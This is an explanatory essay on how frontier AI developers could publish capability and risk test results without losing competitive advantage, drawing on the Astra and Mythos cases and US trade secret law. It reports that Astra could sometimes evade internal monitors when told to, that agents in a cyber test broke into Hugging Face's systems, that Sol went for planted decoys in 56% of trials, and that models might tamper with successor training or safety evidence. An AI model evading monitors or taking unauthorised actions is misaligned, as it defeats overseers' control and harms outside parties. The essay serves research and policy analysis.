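# Disclosing capability test results and risk evaluations of frontier AI without harming competitiveness

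## What do frontier AI developers test, and who sees the results?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and publish some of the results. People who work on AI policy debate whether the companies could publish much more without helping their competitors. The answer depends heavily on what information the tests produce.

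A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build them. These companies don't know in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do. More computing power and data make models more capable in a roughly predictable way, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that surprises can happen during training. Developers therefore run capability tests, which are structured trials that measure what a model can do, usually in one subject at a time.

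### The subjects

Most developers test for much the same capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyber attacks, and AI research that a model does by itself. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers harmful manipulation.

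For each subject, a developer sets one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or reconsider its plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new kind.

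Anthropic's policy sets one threshold for both autonomy and misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, which matters much less if the model cannot act on its own. Anthropic becomes concerned when a model has some capacity for independent, goal-directed work and for subterfuge, and people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. In the near term, this is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

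Anthropic will treat its threshold for AI research as crossed if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. Doubling is a stricter condition than it sounds, because it means making two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain, and doubling the speed would raise that to 81-fold (9 × 9). No set of exam questions can settle whether this is happening, so Anthropic has to measure progress in its own laboratory, which makes AI research the most awkward of the subjects to publish on.

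### One test, from threat to threshold

Cyber attack is the easiest subject to follow from start to finish, because OpenAI described a case involving the model GPT-6 Astra in some detail in late summer 2026.

Developers, usually with outside specialists, begin by writing out how an attack would unfold and looking for the steps at which a capable model would make a difference. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact cyber attacks, and then how much that cost might fall with better AI. One such step is turning a flaw in a program into an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants.

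OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, and that the model scored 100%. A perfect score doesn't show the limit of the model's ability, and flaws that have been public for a while may have been in the training data, along with their solutions. Because of this second concern, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text while doing so. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

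Then specialists tested it on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. It found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

OpenAI calls the relevant threshold Critical, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

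- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Neither condition has a number in it. ExploitBench covers known flaws, so no score on it could have settled a threshold about unknown ones, and the expert trials presumably carried most of the weight. How many systems count as "many" was for OpenAI to decide. This is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, and every company came out below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.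 Companies often wrote "severe" or "acceptable" where a measurable condition should have stood. (The researchers graded written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its paperwork.)

For a model well behind the frontier, the Frontier Model Forum considers a comparison with an older model usually enough. If the new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe to release, testing can stop there. Otherwise, testers look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory technique, for example, testers check whether the model can provide it. The most expensive option is a simulation, in which novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two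 groups' success rates.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

A capability test score measures what a model can do under test conditions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a score alone should not be treated as a measure of risk, because results vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's expertise, and because a safe test cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or a real crisis. A risk evaluation is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm from a model is, and it must account for the safeguards around the model and the conditions on which people can use it.

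Astra shows how much a model's capability test results and its risk evaluation can differ. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and released it on 3 September with safeguards it had spent several weeks strengthening. OpenAI strengthened them to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised.

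OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. After agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by planting tempting decoys around the hardest tasks from that test. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also added monitors that can halt suspicious activity, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. The exploit results come from a special-access configuration, so they don't describe what an ordinary customer gets, and the level of risk can vary with who is using the model.

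OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The ExploitBench score is of little help to an outsider who wants to dispute this, because the dispute is about the safeguards. OpenAI's own evidence on them is mixed. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try, and that it had more control than Sol over the written reasoning that the monitors read.

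### Four audiences

Company staff see internal test results first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said publicly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra. The tests were from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. This disclosure was unusually quick, and it came weeks before the public got the detailed results.

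Staff don't all see the same information either. Anthropic periodically writes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Its policy is to share the full text with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular-clearance staff. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, also see the report. A risk report covers more than a capability test. In it, Anthropic has to describe the threats it considered, its evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, its safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

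Some outside evaluators test models, and others review what the company has written. A reviewer of an Anthropic risk report gets a private version with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic commits to such a review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any risk report, though that review may stay private. Access to the company itself also varies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access for outside researchers with a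 pilot programme that appears much more restrictive.

Governments receive test results from companies and also produce their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier systems since November 2023 in areas relevant to national security. It tested for more than a year before releasing its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so for some time the British government knew things about the direction of AI that the public did not.

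The public mostly sees system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on harmful requests, attempts to get around the model's refusals, and alignment, meaning how closely the model follows its developer's intentions. It also covers OpenAI's internal use of the model, which needed safeguards before the release. OpenAI kept revising the card after the release, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the original run incorrectly.

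Anthropic also publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months. It covers all the models the company has on the market and some that it uses only internally, which a system card for a single release can miss. Anthropic may cut material to obey the law, protect privacy, keep dangerous information from people who would exploit it, or guard trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because rivals lack it). It commits to acknowledging each cut and briefly explaining why where it can. The table of contents of its first such report, from February 2026, has one entry that reads only "Appendix redacted".

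### Commitment VII

Companies' decisions about who sees which results have a common reference point in the voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to them. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text is in AGORA's unofficial archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first six pledges concern how a company assesses and manages severe risks. Under Commitment VII, it must be publicly transparent about how it carries out those six, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, it should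 share the fuller detail with trusted actors, including its home government (that of the country where it has its headquarters).

Belfield reads this as a test of proportion, and the wording supports him. A company must weigh commercial sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosure, rather than treat sensitivity alone as a reason to withhold information, though the pledge leaves the weighing to the company. Belfield also shows how a company could disclose the same information at two levels of detail. It could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. But he grants that companies may regard even pre-training forecasts of a model's capability as commercially sensitive, since these could give competitors an idea of performance and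 costs.

The Astra system card suggests why the balance might often favour disclosure. In it, OpenAI describes the model's data and training in a few short paragraphs, disclosing little more than that it used diverse datasets, filtered them, and taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A rival could not build much from that. The test results, by contrast, fill many sections. The case for publishing more results rests on the claim that developers can share them without revealing their methods.

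## What makes AI information commercially sensitive?

AI companies cite trade secrets as one reason for cutting material from safety reports. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, defines "trade secret" in law. Most of what an AI company knows could meet that definition, so it is more useful for identifying what isn't a trade secret than for judging how much a disclosure would hurt the company.

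### The legal definition

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone takes or misuses its trade secrets. Section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code defines the term, and the full text is on the government's GovInfo website.

Almost any financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information is eligible for trade secret protection. According to *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, the term "trade secret" now covers virtually any valuable information, including algorithms. Test scores are therefore eligible, as are a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

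The owner of a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. AI companies can do this fairly easily with much of what matters to them. *Common questions on AI and trade secrecy* (2025), a legal blog post, gives this as the main reason to rely on secrecy rather than patents for algorithms, code, training data, model architecture and weights. A score that a company has published in a system card no longer qualifies. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, requires the information to be "actually secret". A company cannot make a score secret again after publishing it, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against publication even when the harm looks small.

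The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others do not know it. Before 2016, "others" meant the public, but Congress changed it to mean people who could profit from the information. A fact that every AI laboratory knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if the public does not know it.

Finally, those others must not be able to find out the information readily by proper means. The statute allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, which matters a great deal for test results because once a model is on sale, a competitor can pay for access, run a public benchmark and get roughly the same score. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares querying a public model to traditional reverse engineering, in which a competitor buys a product and studies it. The law firm considers distillation, where the competitor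 trains its own model on the answers, a harder case, but measuring a score doesn't require it.

A developer has a stronger case for keeping test results secret when outsiders can't use the model at all, when specialists needed weeks to run the test, or when customers can't get the tested configuration, as with Astra's exploit results.

A company with a real secret still has to show that a particular disclosure would reveal it. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has had trouble doing so. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary includes, among other things, where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued,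 arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Sokhansanj's LawAI commentary, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), had similarly argued in January that xAI probably has valuable secrets about how to choose and use data, but it's much less clear that a high-level summary would expose them.

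xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson (2026) warns that the case could still set a precedent that weakens transparency laws across the country. But if a company struggles to show that a summary of its training data reveals its methods, it would presumably struggle more to show that a test score does, because the score is further removed from the training.

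### Three questions to ask of any item

The definition gives only a yes or a no. A fact worth ten thousand dollars can be a trade secret, and so can a set of weights worth billions. The Seoul pledge asks companies to weigh commercial sensitivity against public benefit, and for that one needs some idea of degree. Three questions help:

- Could a competitor use the information to build something?
- Would it spare a competitor costly experiments?
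- Would it reveal the company's plans, costs or release dates?

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors and patients, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and accused it of using crafted inputs to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), OpenEvidence called the prompt code one of its "crown jewels". *Common questions on AI and trade secrecy* reports that the case against Pathway ended after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. A competitor could build a stolen prompt directly into its own product, but it couldn't do that with OpenEvidence's score on a medical exam.

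The commercial value of experiments is easier to overlook, because part of it lies in the failures. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, lists training data, architecture, tuning methods and knowledge of which approaches failed among the things that give an AI company its edge. A list of failed approaches could save a competitor months, though it would not enable anyone to build a model.

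Costs can also reveal how a developer builds its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclosed about their flagship models of May 2025. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed what their models had cost. IBM reported a total of $10 million, including $2 million to search for good training settings and $2 million for the final pre-training run, the main stage of training. A competitor can see from this that IBM spent as much on finding the settings as on the run that used them. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies may see their computing investment as a competitive advantage.

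The table applies the three questions to eight kinds of information. The answers are judgements, and most would change with the amount of detail.

| Information | Helps a competitor build? | Spares it experiments? | Reveals plans, costs or dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, they are the finished model | Yes, nearly all of them | Partly: size, and so running costs |
| Training methods | Yes | Yes, especially with the failures included | Sometimes |
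| Training data | Yes, if the data or the selection rules are included; a broad summary helps little | Yes, for how to select and filter | Sometimes, through licensing deals |
| Compute use | Not on its own | A little, by showing the scale a result required | Yes, this is the main concern |
| Safeguard details | Yes, but a safeguard rather than a model | Yes, for which safeguards work | Rarely |
| Benchmark scores | No | A little, by showing that a result is possible | Only before release |
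| Threshold findings | No | A little, for the same reason | Before release, and if new safeguards will delay a launch |
| Reasoning of a risk evaluation | Sometimes, if it relies on training details | Sometimes, if it reports internal experiments | Often, if it covers internal use |

Scores and threshold findings are results, and most of the commercial value is in the means of getting them, which are training methods and, to a large extent, training data. The reasoning in a risk evaluation falls somewhere in between, because to explain why it thinks a model is safe, a developer may have to describe how it trained the model and what its staff do with it. Evidence about the speed of AI research inside a company also falls in between, because it is a result but reveals a good deal about the company's plans.

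"Method" can also mean how a developer tested a model, rather than how it built one. The difference matters in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects early thinking among the member companies. They would generally publish the main findings, the results on public benchmarks and an outline of how they ran the tests. They would share the detailed test methods with trusted experts and keep training data private, partly because of "proprietary concerns".

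The Forum mainly worried that disclosure could help people make biological weapons, and it would restrict even a headline finding that was dangerous enough. Its tiers are therefore only indirect evidence of what is commercially sensitive. Still, the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and it puts ordinary results in the public tier and training data in the private one.

The Forum's experts could not agree on whether developers should publish the details of elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Many favored publication, but because there was no consensus, the Forum reserved the details for trusted experts. It suggested that developers might still publish the number of hours spent or the general approach. This compromise would also protect commercial secrets reasonably well, since a competitor learns little from knowing that testers spent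 200 hours on a model.

### A score and the recipe behind it

A test result can reveal far less than the method behind it. In a hypothetical test, a developer asks a model to break into each of 50 practice computer networks. The developer could then publish the sentence "The model completed 31 of 50 intrusion tasks."

The developer could instead publish the training recipe. It generated 40,000 practice networks with known flaws, and rewarded the model only when a program confirmed that the model had reached a marked file. Once the model succeeded half the time, the developer moved it on to harder networks. The developer stopped training the model to imitate human experts' notes because that made it worse. The successful run took three weeks on 4,000 chips.

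A competitor's engineers could start using the recipe the same day, because they would know what practice material to make, how to grade it, when to increase the difficulty and which mistake to avoid. They could also estimate the cost. Running 4,000 chips for three weeks (504 hours) would take about 2 million chip-hours, or roughly $4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Competitors would learn from the score that a model succeeded at 62% of a set of tasks they haven't seen. They couldn't tell whether the developer achieved this with more practice networks, a larger model, better tools or something else.

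The score can still be useful to competitors. Suppose a competitor can think of six training methods, each costs $4 million to try, and at most one works. If one does, trying them in random order will take three and a half attempts and cost $14 million on average. With the recipe, the competitor needs one attempt and saves $10 million. With only the score, it still has to search, so it saves nothing if it was already sure that one of the six would work.

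But the competitor may have doubted that any of the six methods would work. At even odds, it would expect to spend $19 million (halfway between the $14 million average if one works and the $24 million cost of trying all six in vain) for a 50% chance of success. If it concludes from the score that one of the methods does work, it can expect to spend $14 million and succeed, which might be enough to make it start. A score is worth most to a competitor when it is surprising, and very little when other companies have already published similar ones.

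Someone judging the risk would also want to know how many attempts the model had at each network, which tools it used and what each attempt cost. Competitors would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts. But the tools might themselves be a product, and the cost of an attempt would give competitors some idea of the model's size and the prices the company could afford to charge. Disputes tend to start over details like these because what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

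### Models that work inside the company

The overlap is probably greatest where a company uses a model for its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed attempt to separate what developers could disclose about such models from what they might reasonably withhold. It covers any model that does work shaping the company's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. It divides the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

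Under one proposal, developers would report how their internal models score on a few public benchmarks, including RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests long software tasks. They would also report how these models differ from the public ones, whether both belong to the same family, and what share of the computing power for running models internally these models use. Outsiders could then spot a sudden jump in ability and get some idea of how fast research is moving.

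Almost all the commercial risk that Charnock and colleagues identify here comes from the computing figures and the model family. A competitor might learn of a new training run long before release, or see a company shift computing power to internal use and feel pressure to do the same. Their complaint about benchmark scores is that the tests are a burden to run.

Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors and regulators learn the model family first and the public learn it after a short delay. For computing power, a developer could publish a normalised figure, which is a change or ratio rather than the underlying amount. For instance, it might report that internal use had grown by 40% since the last quarter without giving the number of chips. This would hide the size of the company's operations but still reveal the growth, which might set off a race. They recognise this, and would give figures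 that could worsen a race to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

Usage covers what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An outsider could use these facts to estimate how far the damage might spread if a model went wrong. Usage is also the closest of the four categories to a company's working methods, because a competitor might learn where in the training process a model is useful, or discover a use it had not thought of. The proposed remedy is to describe usage broadly in public, for example as "coding assistance", and give the specifics to trusted outsiders. Anthropic has done something similar with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, by sharing internal materials and answering questions for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

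The main worry about disclosing safety mitigations is security. Someone who knows exactly how a company monitors its models may find a way around the monitoring. But outsiders given close access can also find weaknesses before attackers do. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

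Charnock and colleagues would share details of monitors and similar safeguards through secure channels. They worry less about describing alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, because doing so seldom reveals a specific weakness. That is reasonable for security but more doubtful commercially, since competitors may want to copy a technique that makes a model more reliable.

Governance information covers which uses the company forbids, who has access to the models and how staff can raise concerns. Outsiders need it to judge whether anyone could stop a dangerous use. For the company, the risk of disclosure is mostly embarrassment if its rules turn out to be weak. A company may also stop examining itself closely if it expects to publish whatever it finds. Charnock and colleagues suggest broad public summaries and confidential reviews.

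Only information about capabilities and usage, then, raises much concern that a competitor will learn something useful. The four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would prioritise seem to pose little competitive risk under the three-question test. They are the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, the ways its internal models differ from its public ones, its safety mitigations, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review. None of them requires a developer to explain how it trained a model.

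This argument is about what competitors could learn. Charnock and colleagues did not measure competitive harm or identify a developer that lost its lead by publishing a score. They accept that companies will have to decide what to publish until the risks are clearer. Wan and colleagues also treat the costs of transparency as an open question.

Competitive harm from publishing test scores would be hard to measure, because companies usually publish them when they release a model. If a competitor catches up six months later, it may have been spurred by the scores, learned from using the model, hired some of the developer's staff or already been close behind. Clearer evidence would be a case in which a company published a result well before release and a competitor demonstrably changed its plans because of it.

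Private disclosure avoids some of this uncertainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers it low-risk to give sensitive commercial information to a government with good information security. The company would also want to know that the records were exempt from public records requests. The report also argues that, for now, AI companies could become more transparent without giving up anything else they value. That seems plausible for test results, since developers already publish so much without apparent regret.

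### Scores as advertising

Of the 13 developers in Wan and colleagues' index, all but Midjourney, which makes an image generator, published capability results for their flagship models. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 in the same index for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. These companies advertise their results but evidently prefer to keep their methods private.

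Wan and colleagues say companies advertise their scores because they want customers and investors to think their models are better than competitors'. This is good evidence that many scores are harmless to disclose, since a company would be unlikely to put a number in a launch announcement if it expected competitors to gain more from it than customers.

The benchmark scores that companies publish are weaker evidence about how sensitive their unpublished scores are. Marketing departments tend to choose benchmarks on which the model did well. They also publish the scores once the model is on sale, so competitors can already test it themselves and the launch date is no longer secret. Competitors can't test a model that is unreleased or used only inside the company, and its launch date may still be secret.

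Developers publish risk results less often than capability results. Only four of the 13 developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues think companies may fear lawsuits from people harmed by those risks. Such lawsuits would hurt a company in a different way from losing a trade secret, because competitors can't build anything with the news that its model gives dangerous advice.

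Even published scores often lack the information readers need to interpret them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability tests, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A developer could report the overlap as a percentage without revealing the data, so trade secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission.

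At least one company has published detailed results before general release. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic did so for its Mythos model and also disclosed a large jump in the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic evidently thought it was acceptable for competitors to know this. But Mythos's scores were impressive as well as alarming, and a company has much less reason to disclose that its monitors failed.

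## What can governments and the public do with test results?

Customers use test results to choose a model. Governments, companies that run critical systems and the public, many of whom never buy a model, need the results for other decisions. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that reporting makes people aware of risks, gives developers a reason to work more safely, and shows policymakers what they may have to regulate. These aims are rather general, and it is easier to see why a result is useful from the particular decisions that depend on it.

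### Decisions that depend on test results

In April 2026, the British government had to decide whether to warn businesses about Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. The model also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a job the institute thinks would take a human 20 hours.

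On 15 April, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming capable of attacks that used to require rare expertise. Their letter cited the institute's evaluation, The Record reported. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, then wrote to operators of essential services, saying that Ofcom expected them to follow official advice and would ask about their progress.

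People who receive a warning also need to know what to prepare for. If a model is good at finding unknown flaws, software makers should scan their own code before attackers do. If it is good at exploiting known flaws, everyone who uses the software should install updates faster, because attacks will come sooner after a flaw is announced. People could not work out which to do first from a single rating for "cyber risk".

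Results can also help a government plan for misuse. The institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A planner could reasonably worry first about small organisations with weak security.

Security requirements for model weights depend on test results too. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's monitors or access rules. The more harm a model can do, the more reason a government has to require its developer to protect the weights against capable thieves, such as foreign intelligence services. The government needs the results early because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist.

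Finally, outsiders need test results to judge whether a company is keeping its promises. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, although it had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models. Some people argued that the promise didn't require the report to come out at the same time as the model, but for those weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model at all.

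### What a test is worth

A test can be valued by how much it lowers the expected cost of a decision. Suppose an agency thinks it 20% likely that a new model can mount serious attacks. Preparing costs 10, in any unit. If the model can mount such attacks, they cost a further 30 if the agency has prepared and 100 if it hasn't. If the model can't, there are no attacks.

Without a test, the agency compares two averages:

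- Preparing costs 10 + (0.2 × 30) = 16.
- Not preparing costs 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The agency should prepare, at an average cost of 16. With a perfect test, it would prepare only if the model were capable, which happens 20% of the time and would cost 10 + 30 = 40. The average cost would then fall to 8, so the agency should be willing to pay up to 16 − 8 = 8 for the test.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test correctly flags 80% of capable models and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and the agency prepares only when the test flags a model.

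| Model | Test result | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Flagged | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 6.4 |
| Capable | Missed | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Not capable | Flagged | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Not capable | Cleared | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

With the test, the average loss is 11.2, which is 4.8 lower than without it. A perfect test would reduce the loss further, mostly by catching the few capable models that this one misses.

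The agency is right to prepare after a flag and not after a clear result. Preparing costs 10 and saves 70 if the model is capable, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is capable is above 10/70, or about 14%. A flag raises that probability from 20% to 67% (0.16 out of 0.24), and a clear result lowers it to about 5% (0.04 out of 0.76). Information would have no value to this agency if every possible result left the probability above 14%, since the agency would prepare anyway.

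### Compute figures and release announcements

Governments can learn more about what a model can do from test results than from knowing how much computing power the developer used to train it or from waiting for its release.

Suppose that 60% of attack-capable models used an unusually large amount of computing power, but so did 40% of the others. If the agency prepares only for the models that used that much, its average cost is (0.12 × 40) + (0.08 × 100) + (0.32 × 10) = 16, the same as with no information. These percentages are invented, but they show that an indicator can be right more often than not and still be useless for a decision.

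Training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability in particular. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a government that knew only the compute figure could have inferred that the model was large, but not that it could break into a browser. Computing power also matters after training. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos got further in the institute's simulated attacks the more text it was allowed to process, up to the limit of the test.

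A government can use the amount of compute a model was trained with to decide who must test, and then rely on the tests. Kolt and colleagues describe how President Biden's executive order on AI initially required test results only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on genetic data.

Governments that wait for a release announcement often act too late. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model. Anthropic then decided against a general release, so a government waiting for one would not have acted.

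### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

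Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. According to the system card, the browser in this kind of test ran without some of its usual defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The high count is therefore evidence that Mythos can reliably exploit flaws, not that Firefox had 181 separate ones.

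Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. This was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access to the model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction, so anyone who checked only whether the company followed that policy would have missed the most important risk.

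Anthropic withheld the details of most flaws because more than 99% of them were still unpatched. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. This lets the company prove later what it had written in April without helping attackers now. Until the document is published, outsiders can't judge from the hash whether the flaw is serious.

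### Time for defenders

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. All of them could use Mythos to search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

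The head start was bound to be short. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small group of companies. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Only three months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

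Some defenders used the time to fix flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had much more trouble. They had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

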